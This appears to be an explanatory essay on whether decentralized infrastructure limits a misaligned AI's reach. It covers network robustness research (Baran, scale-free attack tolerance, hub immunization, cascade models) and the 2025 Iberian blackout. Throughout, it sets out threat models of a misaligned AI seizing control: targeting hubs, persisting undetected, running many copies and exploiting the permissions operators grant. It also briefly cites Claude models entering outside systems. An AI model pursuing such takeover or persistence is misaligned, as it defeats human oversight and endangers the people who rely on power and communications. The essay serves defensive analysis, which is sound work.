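# Does decentralized infrastructure limit or extend the reach of a misaligned AI?

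## What decentralization, reach and a capable adversary mean

Infrastructure is decentralized when many separate parts do work that one central facility could do. Thousands of rooftop solar panels and batteries can supply electricity in place of a large power station, and a company can keep its records on machines in a dozen cities instead of in one data center. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Whether decentralized infrastructure resists such a system may depend on the infrastructure and the kind of harm. Many people expect it to, because an adversary that captures or breaks one part gains only that part. People can also disagree about this question because they use "decentralized" to mean different arrangements.

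Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that decentralized defenses could limit a misaligned AI. The essay answers a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which one AI outgrows every rival and, in the darker of two endings, wipes out humanity. Buterin objects that the scenario lets the leading AI grow while everybody else's defenses stay roughly where they are. He thinks a sudden and complete victory would be much harder if local authorities outside the AI's control ran physical security, the AI could not break into all their defenses at once, and it could not persuade the public that defense is pointless. Even a good chance of partial failure, he adds, might deter an attempt. He calls these arguments speculative and admits that the point about local authorities could go either way, since governments might all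 come to depend on one contractor. The essay fits his wider case for defensive technology, which he described to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, as an answer to concentrated human power as well as to AI.

One argument against the expectation is that separate organizations can depend on the same AI model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, says that a small number of general-purpose AI models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. One flaw could therefore affect a hospital, a bank and a school that share no building, owner or cable. If the shared model is misaligned, it does not have to break into any of them. This is compatible with Buterin's argument, which assumes that the local defenders do not all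 rely on something the AI controls. The disagreement is about how often that assumption holds.

### Three shapes of network

Much of the language for this subject goes back to Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation. In *On Distributed Communications*, Baran (1964) asked how several hundred communications stations could stay in contact after an enemy nuclear attack. He compared three shapes of network. In a centralized network, every station connects to one central point, forming a star, and losing the center cuts off every station. A decentralized network joins several of these stars into a larger star, with an extra link or so, and does not always rely on a single point. A distributed network is a grid or mesh in which each station connects to several neighbors and no station is the center.

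Baran favored distributed networks over those he called decentralized, in which he wrote that losing a small number of nodes could still destroy communications. In everyday use, "decentralized" covers both kinds, so people can wrongly credit the weaker kind with the resilience of the stronger. A popular story that the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, was designed to survive nuclear strikes has added to the stronger kind's reputation. Baran told Wired that the story was wrong, and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf says on the Internet Hall of Fame site that Baran's work at RAND did not lead to the ARPANET.

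In a network of ten stations, A and B are linked to each other, and each is also linked to four small stations of its own. Each station is a node, and its degree is the number of connections it has, so the small stations have degree one and A and B have degree five. A node with far more connections than most is a hub, so A and B are hubs. Removing one small station leaves the other nine connected, but removing A isolates each of its four small stations and leaves a connected group of only five, made up of B and its small stations. Network theorists call the largest set of nodes still connected to one another the giant component, and they use its size as a rough measure of whether a network works.

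Baran measured survival in the same way, as the percentage of stations that survived the attack and could still reach the largest single group of survivors. He deliberately made the measure conservative by counting smaller groups as useless. He used a redundancy level to describe how richly a network is connected. Joining ten nodes takes at least nine links, as in the sketch above, and any such minimal network has a redundancy level of one. A grid with twice as many links has level two. He modeled a square array of 324 stations, varying both the redundancy level and the probability that the attack would destroy each station.

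The giant component is a better measure for a telephone network than for some other services. A neighborhood with its own solar panels and batteries may still have power after it loses its connection to the rest of the grid, but Baran's measure would count it as lost. An intruder can also travel along the links that carry a service, so a network that stays well connected is not safer in every respect.

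### Kinds of decentralization

Baran's shapes describe only connections. A system can also have parts in many locations, with many owners, under many controllers, or running many different programs, and it can have any one of these without the others. The most familiar attempt to sort these out is Buterin's 2017 essay *The Meaning of Decentralization*. As Axelsen, Jensen and Ross (2022) summarize it in *When is a DAO Decentralized?*, the architectural dimension is how many computers make up the system, the political dimension is how many people or organizations control those computers, and the logical dimension is whether the system's interface and data structures behave as one object or as many.

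*The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, from the venture capital firm a16z, argues that of Buterin's three dimensions, only the distribution of power should be called decentralization, and that computer science has better terms for the rest, such as "redundant" and "fault tolerant". That narrower definition suits people who care about who governs a blockchain. It is too narrow here, because a flood or an intruder can take out machines in one building however many people share control of them. Buterin's dimensions also don't capture whether computers share the same software. A thousand computers under a thousand controllers may all run the same program, with the same flaw.

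In *Defining Decentralization*, Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026) separate the senses more exactly. They draw a system as a graph and count how many instances of a thing exist, how many nodes hold them, and how many centers those nodes fall under. Counting centers requires first choosing what makes a center, such as ownership or authority, and they call that choice the anchor. Suppose a program runs as 300 copies on 40 machines owned by 12 companies. With ownership as the anchor, the program has 12 centers. If one supplier can change all 300 copies with an update, the program has only one center when the anchor is authority over updates. Both counts are correct, but the second would matter much more to a misaligned AI.

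Szeląg and colleagues note that a cryptocurrency's nodes may be in a single data center or even on the same host machine, although people commonly regard cryptocurrencies as decentralized.

A predictive text app on a phone can improve its suggestions by federated learning. Each phone trains a model on its owner's typing and periodically sends the changes to the model, but not the typing, to a central server, which merges them into a shared model. The data are decentralized because they stay on the phones, but the communication is centralized because every phone depends on the one server. In Baran's scheme, the network is a star. Szeląg and colleagues point out that researchers nevertheless describe federated learning as decentralized, and then divide it into "centralized" and "decentralized" versions. An intruder on one phone would find one person's typing, while an intruder on the server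 could alter the model that every phone uses.

### Three parts of reach

The reach of a misaligned AI also covers three quantities. Access is how many systems the AI can enter, damage is how much service it can stop, and persistence is how hard it is to remove. These can vary separately. An AI could stay in a network for months without stopping anything, and removing it would not by itself restart a service it had stopped.

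Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, draw a related distinction in their work on loss of control over AI. They plot 12 scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how difficult the harm is to interrupt). Outcomes range from deviations, which are fairly easy to contain, through events that people could contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, to human extinction. The plot uses economic impact to stand in for both measures, so it is weak evidence of how independently they vary, but the distinction does not depend on the plot. The researchers consider access at an earlier stage, through an AI's affordances (the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world) and its permissions (what its operators authorize it to do with them).

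One design change can move the three parts of reach in different directions. Suppose a health service moves its patient records from one data center to forty clinics, each with its own server and administrator. The damage from losing any one server falls, because the other thirty-nine clinics keep working. The effect on access is less clear. An intruder has forty servers to try instead of one, and the least carefully run server will be the easiest to get into. But if the clinics share no passwords or software, getting into one server doesn't give access to the others. Persistence probably rises. Staff at a single data center can search one building and restore the records from one clean backup, whereas forty administrators would all have to finish the same job. If the clinics exchange data, a copy of the AI that one administrator missed could spread to the others again.

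### Chance and a capable adversary

Engineers add spare parts mainly to protect against chance failures. If each of *k* routes between two stations fails independently with probability *p*, then all of them fail together with probability *p^k*. With *p* at one in ten, three routes reduce the risk to one in a thousand. *On Distributed Communications Networks* (Baran, 1962) states that the benefit is exponential if the disturbance is statistically independent for each added element.

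Now let *q* be the probability of some event that takes out every route at once. The risk of losing all of them becomes

*q* + (1 − *q*)*p^k*.

If *q*, the chance that a single event cuts every route, is one in a hundred, the risk of losing all routes is about 1.1 percent with three routes and about 1.0 percent with six. Adding more routes cannot bring the risk below *q*. Such events sometimes happen by chance, as when a flood reaches three cables in one trench, but a capable adversary looks for ways to cause them.

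Baran made the same distinction in 1964, writing that ordinary hardware failures would occur at random through the network, but that a designer facing an enemy must consider the worst case. In the ten-station sketch, a random loss hits one of the two hubs two times in ten, while an attacker who knows the layout can hit a hub every time. A capable adversary also learns from what it finds, waits for a good moment, and acts in many places at once, so that repair crews and spare capacity cannot move from one problem to the next.

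Each of these abilities weakens an assumption in Baran's reasoning. He considered an attacker trying to cut a grid in two by destroying the 32 links across its middle. If each weapon works half the time, the attacker needs 288 weapons, or nine per link, for a better than 90 percent chance of success. Baran added that the attack fails if the attacker misjudges the supply of weapons, their effects, or the links themselves. An adversary that can study the network for as long as it likes makes fewer such mistakes. Baran also allowed designers to add ordinary breakdowns to the expected losses from attack, provided that the enemy doesn't know which parts are out of order. An adversary watching from inside the network may know this, and can wait to attack until a spare is being repaired.

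His defense was to make an attack expensive by using many stations, each of which an enemy would have to destroy separately. Each additional bomb costs money, but extending a software attack to another target may take little extra effort if the targets are alike.

Human attackers can choose, learn and wait too, but a human team cannot duplicate its best member. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that anyone with a trained model, the supporting software and suitable hardware can run more instances without training it again. It also cautions against inferring too much from the number of copies, because each needs computing power, memory and energy, may need local information and permissions to be useful, and may not coordinate reliably with the others. There is evidence of AI operating at large scale, though in pursuit of human aims. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Anthropic,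 the company that develops the Claude models, said it had thwarted the first documented large-scale cyberattack in which AI did most of the work. In the 2026 incidents in which Claude models entered outside systems, by contrast, Anthropic found a single copy at work in each run and no attempt at coordination.

Copies of a model may not need to coordinate to act alike. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that because so many people send Claude messages, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". The passage concerns ordinary requests, but the same reasoning applies to a bad disposition, which could appear wherever the model runs, even in unconnected organizations. Local safeguards and circumstances would still affect what each copy could do.

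An AI may also be inside the infrastructure before anything goes wrong, because the operators put it there. For example, an AI that schedules repairs for forty utilities starts with whatever permissions they gave it, whereas Baran's enemy had to reach each station from outside.

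## Random failure and deliberate attack on the best-connected nodes

A breakdown in the ten-station network usually takes out a small station, whereas an informed attacker can always choose a hub. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási measured how much that difference matters in networks with thousands of nodes. They found that some networks can lose many nodes by chance with little effect but fall apart after losing a few well-chosen ones. Such infrastructure could run through years of ordinary faults without serious trouble, and that record would be poor evidence of how it would fare against a misaligned AI.

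### Two networks and two kinds of loss

The physicists compared two computer-generated networks. The first was an Erdős–Rényi random graph, in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked. Most nodes in such a graph have close to the average number of links, and very large hubs practically never occur.

The second network grows one node at a time. Each new node links to a fixed number of existing nodes, and the chance that it links to a particular node is proportional to the number of links that node already has. A new node is therefore five times as likely to link to a node with ten links as to one with two. Early leads grow, and the finished network has many nodes with few links and a few hubs with very many. The share of nodes with *k* links falls roughly as 1/*k*³, so doubling the number of links makes a node about eight times rarer. Physicists call this pattern a power law,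 and they call the network scale-free because no typical number of links describes its nodes.

Both networks had 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, or four links per node on average, so they differed only in how the links were distributed. Albert and colleagues removed nodes either at random, to imitate breakdowns, or starting with the best-connected, to imitate an attack. They tracked the size of the giant component and the average number of links on the shortest route between two nodes, called the average path length. In the scale-free network, the average path length did not change when 5 percent of the nodes failed at random. It doubled when an attack removed the best-connected 5 percent, and the network broke up once the attack had removed about 18 percent.

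They then tested a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes and 12,200 links. Each node was a domain, a whole network under one administration, such as an internet provider's. Removing 2.5 percent of the domains at random left the average path length unchanged. Removing the best-connected 2.5 percent more than tripled it, and removing about 3 percent, or fewer than 200 domains, broke the map into fragments. A sample of 325,729 web pages, joined by hyperlinks, broke up when the best-connected 6.7 percent were removed. The map is a quarter-century old, so these figures do not describe today's internet, but they started a long argument about whether decentralized networks have an "Achilles' heel".

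### The threshold for chance losses

*Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, by Cohen, Erez and colleagues, explains why hubs make a network so resistant to random failure. It calculates the critical threshold, which is the fraction of nodes whose loss makes the giant component disappear.

Imagine a message that follows a link to the node at its other end. It is more likely to arrive at a well-connected node than at a small one, because a node with ten links is at the end of ten links and a node with one link is at the end of only one. The average degree of the nodes that messages reach in this way is

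κ = ⟨*k*²⟩ / ⟨*k*⟩,

where ⟨*k*⟩ is the average degree in the network and ⟨*k*²⟩ is the average of the squared degrees. The message arrived by one of those links, which leaves κ − 1 links to continue on. If a fraction *f* of the nodes has failed at random, each onward link leads to a working node with probability 1 − *f*. The message then has, on average, (κ − 1)(1 − *f*) ways forward. If that number is above one, the set of nodes it can reach keeps growing, and a giant component exists. If it is below one, every route soon runs out. The network breaks up when the number equals one, which happens at

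*f*<sub>c</sub> = 1 − 1/(κ − 1).

The formula assumes that, apart from the differences in degree, the links join nodes at random and form few short loops.

In a random graph with an average degree of four, ⟨*k*²⟩ is 4² + 4 = 20, so κ is 5 and the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75 percent. Albert and colleagues reported a much lower threshold, about 28 percent, for a random graph with the same average degree. The formula is probably the better guide to random failure. Barabási's textbook *Network Science* shows a simulated random graph with an average degree of two that falls apart after losing about half its nodes, as the formula predicts.

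A few large hubs raise the threshold because the formula squares each node's degree. In another network with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, 200 hubs have 102 links each and the other 9,800 nodes have two. The average degree is still four, but ⟨*k*²⟩ is now 212 and κ is 53, so the threshold for random failures is about 98 percent. Nearly all random failures hit nodes with two links, and the surviving hubs keep the rest connected.

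Removing the 200 hubs, by contrast, breaks the network into small, disconnected groups, even though the hubs are only 2 percent of its nodes. They hold 51 percent of all link ends, so the other nodes lose about half their links. A message that reaches one of those nodes has only one onward link, which survives with a probability of 49 percent. That leaves an average of 0.49 onward links per node reached, and a message needs an average above one to spread through the network.

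Hubs alone do not make a network fragile. Suppose instead that 100 hubs have 103 links each and the other 9,900 nodes have three each. The average degree is again four, and the threshold for random losses is about 96 percent. Removing every hub eliminates only about a quarter of the other nodes' links. A message that reaches one of these nodes has two onward links, each with a 74 percent chance of surviving. That leaves about 1.5 ways forward on average, so most of the remaining nodes stay connected. The first network depended on its hubs because its small nodes had so few links.

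For real networks, *Network Science* gives estimates of the share of nodes whose loss causes a break-up:

| Network | Random losses | Best-connected nodes first |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | 92% | 16% |
| Email | 92% | 4% |
| Mobile phone calls | 78% | 20% |
| Power grid | 61% | 20% |

The threshold for random losses depends on assumptions about the hubs. The formula gives 97 percent for a map of 192,244 internet routers, the machines that pass data between networks. Cohen and colleagues estimated more than 99 percent by assuming an internet of over a million nodes, with correspondingly larger hubs. *Network robustness and fragility* gives a little over 80 percent for a network in which very large hubs are rare. All of these thresholds are far above any plausible level of random failure.

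The power grid has no huge hubs, so it lacks the extra tolerance for random losses that they provide. Its threshold for such losses is slightly below the textbook's figure of 63 percent for a randomly wired network of the same size. An attacker who targeted the best-connected nodes would still need to remove only a third as many nodes to break up the grid as would have to fail at random. *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks* (Magnien, Latapy and Guillaume, 2009) reports a similar gap in random graphs, where Albert and colleagues had seen no substantial difference between attack and failure. An informed adversary therefore has some advantage in every type of network discussed so far, and hubs increase that advantage. A grid that also depends on a communication network may break up even sooner.

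### Whether the internet has hubs at its center

Engineers do not join routers at random, although the formula assumes they do. In *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) argued that this makes the scale-free picture of the internet badly wrong. A router can handle only so much data per second, so it can have many slow connections or a few fast ones. Long-distance cables are expensive, so providers have reason to combine traffic from many users locally and carry it over a few high-capacity links. Core routers therefore have few connections. The routers with the most connections are at the edge, where they gather traffic from local users, and losing one has only local effects.

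The paper's main example was Abilene, the backbone of a US academic network, which published the details of its equipment. Abilene was a sparse mesh of fast links between routers in 11 cities, with no hubs at its center. The paper reports the same pattern in regional academic networks and commercial providers. It also compares two small model networks whose nodes had exactly the same set of degrees, or numbers of links. The network modeled on Abilene could carry about 576 billion bits per second, while the one with its hubs in the middle could carry only about 4.9 billion, so no sensible provider would build it.

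This is a strong objection to predicting damage from the number of connections. It is weaker evidence that the internet has no weak points, which Doyle and colleagues did not claim. An adversary that understood how a network carries traffic would have no reason to choose targets by their number of connections.

One could reply that Albert and colleagues tested a map of domains, whereas Abilene is a network of routers. But *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* calls physical attacks on a node in a domain map "largely meaningless", because a link between two domains stands for a business relationship and a large provider has equipment in many buildings. It adds that a serious test would have to include how networks detect a lost connection and reroute traffic around it. The first point is convincing for bombs and cut cables, but weaker for an adversary that works through software, because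 a provider with equipment in hundreds of buildings may still have one central authority over its configuration. Whoever controlled that authority might be able to disable the whole provider at once.

In another reply, posted to a mailing list for network operators, sgorman1 (2005, *Re: The Internet is not scale-free*) accepted that the scale-free model fails to describe the internet but had not seen a refutation of the empirical work. A mailing-list post is weak evidence, but this one separates two claims that are easy to confuse: that the internet grew as the scale-free model describes, and that removing its most connected parts does unusual damage. The second could be true even if the model is wrong.

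In *Scale-free networks are rare* (2019), Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset tested nearly a thousand networks from biology, technology, social life and other fields, and found strong evidence of a power law in few of them. For most, a log-normal distribution fitted at least as well. Albert and Barabási had already acknowledged in their review *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks* that many complex networks, including the power grid, are not scale-free.

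Exact power laws are rare, but a network can withstand chance failures and still be vulnerable to attacks on its hubs without one. The threshold for chance losses depends only on the average degree and the average squared degree, and many other distributions can also make the average squared degree large. The network with 200 hubs is not scale-free, since its nodes have only two different degrees, yet it survives almost any chance failure and falls to an attack on 2 percent of its nodes. The prediction that the threshold for chance losses approaches 100 percent as a network grows does depend on the power law. It requires hubs that keep getting larger, and real equipment can support only so many connections.

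Magnien and colleagues accept the basic results but call them "much less striking than generally thought". One reason is that removing a hub also removes all its links, and if attacks are measured by links removed instead of nodes, scale-free networks are no more fragile than random graphs. The number of links lost does not explain the damage, because removing the same number at random does not break the network. It matters that most of the lost links lead to nodes with other connections. Magnien and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to attack comes less from hubs than from the many nodes with very few links, which fits the contrast between the networks with 200 and 100 hubs above.

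Whether to count nodes or links depends on what takes an adversary effort. Someone cutting cables has to cut each link separately, so disconnecting a hub takes more work than disconnecting a node with few links. An intruder who takes over the machine at the hub gets control of all its links at once. The second case is closer to what people fear from a misaligned AI, so the original count by nodes is probably more relevant, provided that the hub is not much harder to enter than other machines.

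The adversary also needs an accurate map. Magnien and colleagues tested two maps of internet routers. One averaged 2.8 links per router and broke up much as the theory predicted. The other covered a denser core and averaged 9.4 links per router, and almost all of its links had to be removed before its largest component shrank much. The researchers warn that measurements of the internet give a partial and biased view of it. Commercial providers make the view from outside worse by keeping their layouts confidential. This secrecy gives them some protection against an AI that has to study a network from a distance, but not against one that the provider uses to run the network.

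### Staying connected and staying useful

Average path length can be misleading once a network has split. Crucitti, Latora and colleagues, in *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks*, compare two networks of five nodes. In one, all five are connected, seven pairs directly and three pairs through one node in between, which gives an average path length of 1.3. In the other, three nodes are linked to each other and two are isolated. No route leads to the isolated nodes, so they are usually left out. The average for the remaining three is 1, which makes the broken network look better connected than the intact one.

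They propose a measure called efficiency, which averages the inverse of the distance between each pair of nodes and counts a pair with no route as zero. Efficiency is 0.85 for the first network and 0.30 for the second. By this measure, scale-free networks still tolerated random failures and suffered badly from attacks, so the main finding of 2000 does not depend on the flaw.

Some of the more impressive figures for the internet's resilience to random failure need a closer look. Albert and Barabási report that random losses of up to 60 percent of the domains leave the average path length unaffected, a far larger share than the 2.5 percent in the original paper. But that average covers only the largest connected group, the giant component. In *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*, Link, LaViolette and colleagues studied a network with a distribution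 of links like the one reported for the internet. When each node had a 50 percent chance of failing, only about 25 percent of the survivors, or one in eight of the original nodes, were still in the giant component. The network still counted as intact by the definition of the threshold because the giant component had not disappeared, even though most of the surviving nodes were cut off from it.

Cohen and his colleagues noted in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* that deliberate attacks also do serious harm well before the network reaches its break-up threshold. An AI could stop a great deal of service without reaching that threshold, so the threshold is a poor measure of the damage it could do. Measures based only on connections also don't account for capacity. When a busy router fails, its traffic moves to other routers, and Albert and Barabási point out that these may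 be unable to handle the extra load. A loss that looks harmless on a map of connections can therefore start a cascade of failures.

### Protecting the hubs

All these tests remove nodes, but a misaligned AI that got into a hub might gain more by leaving it running. A working hub could give the AI access to thousands of other systems, and the giant component would not shrink.

Albert and Barabási describe a result by Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani on how hubs help infections spread through networks. In a random graph, an infection reaches the whole network only if it spreads faster than some critical rate. In a scale-free network that rate falls to zero, so even a weakly contagious infection can spread. This happens because hubs are easy to infect and have many neighbors to infect in turn.

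Defenders can also use this fact, because hubs are few. For a program that can cross every link, immunizing a node has the same effect as removing it, so the break-up figures in the table above also indicate how many nodes defenders would have to immunize. On the email network, defenders who chose nodes at random would have to immunize about 92 percent of them to confine any outbreak to a small group. If they started with the best-connected nodes, 4 percent would be enough. These figures assume complete immunity, which is optimistic, but the gap is large enough that targeting hubs would still take far fewer immunizations if immunity were imperfect.

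Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani reached the same conclusion in *Immunization of complex networks* (2002). Random immunization failed to stop infections in scale-free networks even when it covered an unrealistically large share of the nodes, while immunizing the best-connected nodes sharply reduced the networks' vulnerability. Reuven Cohen, Shlomo Havlin and Daniel ben-Avraham showed in *Efficient immunization strategies for computer networks and populations* (2003) that defenders can get much of this benefit without knowing how many connections each node has, which is useful for decentralized infrastructure because often nobody has a complete map of it.

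Protecting the hubs also makes service harder to stop. If the owners of the 200 hubs in the earlier example could make them impossible to disable, the hubs would stay connected even after an attacker removed all the other 9,800 nodes, because about half of the hubs' links lead to other hubs. The hubs would then have no one left to serve, but the attacker would have had to disable 9,800 nodes one by one. Baran wanted to force the same sort of effort on his enemy.

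Protecting hubs against a capable adversary is harder than vaccination because an AI could look for flaws in a hub's defenses for as long as it stayed unnoticed. If all the hubs use the same security product, a single flaw could expose them all. Defenders also have to protect the right nodes, and Doyle and colleagues showed that on the internet these may not be the ones with the most connections. When hubs have separate owners, each owner has less incentive to pay for protection because much of the benefit goes to everyone connected to the hub. Even so, defending a few hundred sites well is a more realistic goal than defending ten thousand.

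### Wiring that resists both kinds of loss

Designers can also make a network less dependent on its hubs, but this can take more links. *Network Science* gives the example of a star in which six links connect one hub to six outer nodes. Removing the hub disconnects all the outer nodes from one another. Linking the outer nodes to one another keeps them connected without the hub, but doubles the number of links. For large networks, the book describes a compromise that needs fewer added links, with one very large hub and the same modest number of links for every other node. The hub helps the network survive random failures. If the other nodes have enough links to stay connected without it, an attacker who removes the hub does serious damage but has no other hubs to target.

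Most operators already have a network and cannot start again. In *Mitigation of Malicious Attacks on Networks*, Schneider, Moreira and colleagues (2011) studied how much moving a few links could improve a network's robustness. Because the break-up threshold ignores everything that happens before the collapse, they used a different measure. They removed the best-connected nodes one after another, calculated the fraction of all the original nodes in the giant component at each stage, and averaged the results. This average is close to zero for a large star network. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when every node is linked to every other, because the giant component then shrinks only by the nodes removed. *Network resilience*, a 2020 review, lists this type of measure and the threshold as the two usual ways to describe robustness.

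The rewiring was tested on a model of the European power grid, with 1,254 nodes and 1,811 lines, and on a map of 1,098 internet service points with 6,089 connections. Two links could exchange endpoints only if the swap improved the score without increasing the total length of cable. Every node kept the same number of links. Changing about 5 percent of the links raised the score by 45 percent for the grid and 55 percent for the internet map. Changing two connections in the grid raised its score by 15 percent.

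The new wiring keeps more nodes connected during an attack, but it hardly changed the break-up threshold in either network. An AI that could disable only a moderate number of nodes would do less damage than before, but one that could reach the threshold would gain almost as much as it would have from the old design.

When Schneider and colleagues let the process run without a limit on the number of changes, the networks took on what they called an "onion-like" structure. The best-connected nodes form a core surrounded by rings of nodes with progressively fewer links. Almost any two nodes with the same degree are joined by a route that avoids better-connected nodes, so the outer rings can stay connected after the core is removed. Routes are slightly longer on average. According to *Structure and dynamics of core-periphery networks* (2013), a later mathematical analysis confirmed that onion-like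 networks have nearly optimal resistance to both random losses and the loss of high-degree nodes.

The onion structure is the solution when each node must keep its original degree. When Schneider and colleagues fixed only the total number of links, the networks lost their hubs and every node ended up with nearly the same number of connections. This is close to the distributed mesh that Baran recommended in 1964. It resists targeted attack well because no node is much better connected than the others, but it loses the extra tolerance of random failures that hubs provide and the savings that lead providers to combine their traffic.

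Zeng and Liu (2012), in *Enhancing network robustness for malicious attacks*, found that making a network more robust to the loss of nodes does not guarantee that it becomes more robust to the loss of links. The best network for surviving link failures looks entirely different from an onion. They could improve both kinds of robustness with a method that considered them together, even when the cost of moving links was limited. A designer therefore has to decide which losses to prepare for, and an adversary that can disable both nodes and links may attack whichever the designer neglected.

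Such a plan is harder to carry out when a network has many owners. One company could manage to move 5 percent of the lines in the grid model, or about 90, but several national operators would have to agree on which lines to move and who should pay, even though much of the benefit might go to their neighbors.

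## How failure spreads inside one power grid

A better-connected grid can lose more parts before it splits, but it can still black out if the remaining parts cannot carry the redirected power. When a power line disconnects, its current shifts to other lines almost at once, in proportions that depend on the electrical properties of the whole network. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and if it touches a tree or its protective equipment disconnects it, the current shifts again.

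When part of a grid fails, the power it carried may shift to a route that is not nearby. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) gives the example of a small network in which node 2 fails. In many network models, its load would shift to its neighbors, nodes 1 and 3. Under Kirchhoff's laws, which govern how current divides in a circuit, the power flows through nodes 5 and 6 instead, and node 3 carries none. Dividing a grid among many owners does not keep a failure local, because current crosses the boundaries between their sections.

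### The overload model

A widely used model of such cascades comes from *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002), by Motter and Lai. In the model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of energy or information at each time step, along the shortest path between them. The load *L* of a node is the number of these paths that pass through it. Capacity costs money, so the model gives each node only somewhat more than it needs in normal use:

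*C* = (1 + α)*L*.

Here *C* is the node's capacity, and α, the tolerance, is its spare capacity as a fraction of its normal load. With an α of 0.2, every node can carry 20 percent more than its normal load. The simulation then removes one node. The paths that ran through it move to other routes, which changes loads across the network, and any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails too. The simulation recalculates the loads after each round of failures and stops when every remaining node can carry its load.

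For example, in a ring of five stations, each station is the midpoint of exactly one shortest path between two others, so its load is one if endpoints don't count. Removing a station leaves a line of four. The two middle stations now carry two paths each, double their normal load. Unless α is at least 1, both fail and leave the two end stations isolated. Losing one station therefore stops the whole network, even though the other four were still connected immediately after the loss.

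Motter and Lai ran the model on scale-free networks of about 5,000 nodes. Removing a random node usually did little, because most nodes carry little load. When every node had 20 percent spare capacity, removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even when every node had twice the capacity it normally needed, such a removal shrank the largest connected group by more than 20 percent. In a network where every node had exactly three links, neither kind of removal caused a cascade, even with only 5 percent spare capacity. This result favors the even mesh that Baran recommended, at least against the loss of a single node.

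They also tested a map of the western US power grid, with 4,941 nodes. Removing a random node or one with many connections did not cause a large cascade. But removing one node with a very high load cut the largest connected group to less than half its size, even at an α of 1. This supports Doyle and colleagues' objection about the internet, that the number of connections a node has can be a poor guide to how much it matters.

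*Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applies the model to the lines of the British high-voltage grid instead of its nodes. With 50 percent spare capacity, the loss of one line set off a cascade that reached distant parts of the country.

These results describe what can happen in a network with limited capacity, but they are poor forecasts for any real grid, where power does not follow the shortest path. In their review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020) caution that such models demonstrate possible mechanisms and don't give precise predictions. Small modeling choices also change the results. Models that disconnect one overloaded line at a time and recalculate the flows after each step produce blackouts of many sizes, in roughly the proportions found in historical records. Models that remove all the overloaded parts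 at once, as Motter and Lai's does, produce blackouts that cluster around two sizes.

### How well a map predicts a blackout

Hines and his colleagues compared measures based on maps with a model closer to the physics. They simulated 40 areas of the eastern US grid, with 336 to 1,473 nodes each, and a standard test network of 300 nodes. After each loss, the model recalculated the flows using simplified power equations and disconnected lines that stayed overloaded for several seconds. If the grid split, the model adjusted the generators in each piece and then cut off customers until supply matched demand. They measured the size of the blackout by the amount of demand cut off.

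The main map-based measure was connectivity loss, the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach. Its correlation with blackout size was 0.48 across all simulations, so it accounted for less than a quarter of the variation. The correlation was only 0.21 for random failures. Many disturbances that reduced connectivity by less than 10 percent caused very large blackouts. Hines and colleagues conclude that connectivity loss roughly predicts only the minimum size of the resulting blackout.

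On average, losing ten random nodes blacked out 20 percent of demand, and losing the ten that carried the most power blacked out 72 percent. Ten nodes are at most about 3 percent of each network, so random losses can black out a fifth of a grid's demand long before they reach its break-up threshold. As in the simpler models, informed attacks did more harm on average than random losses. The researchers suggest that defending the substations that carry the most power or have the most connections is probably cost-effective.

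In both kinds of model, a cascade is a series of overloads that more capacity could prevent. The simplified power equations also leave out voltage changes. The largest recent European blackout began with voltage problems on lines that were carrying too little power.

### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, calls it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind. ENTSO-E's panel of 49 experts published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026. The blackout was an accident. The chair of ENTSO-E's board said that nothing in the October report indicated a cyberattack, according to The Sun (Malaysia).

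The sequence depends on reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Long lines that carry little current produce it, and an excess raises the voltage. Generators can absorb reactive power, and so can devices called shunt reactors. If the voltage still gets too high, protective equipment disconnects generators to prevent damage.

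The day looked like a normal spring day, with strong sun and wind in the southwest and exports of about 5 gigawatts (GW). Shortly after noon, the grid's voltage and power flows swung up and down in two episodes of oscillation. As Modern Power Systems recounts from the factual report, operators calmed the oscillations by reducing exports to France and bringing more lines into service, among other steps. These measures also left lines carrying less power, and the voltage rose.

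Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low during the oscillations. About 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's briefing *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Staff had to connect the rest manually, and the grid collapsed too quickly for them to do so.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts (MW). Smaller wind and solar sites lose another 208 MW, and net demand on local grids rises by about 317 MW |
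| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20–12:33:21 | The links to Morocco and the alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
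| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

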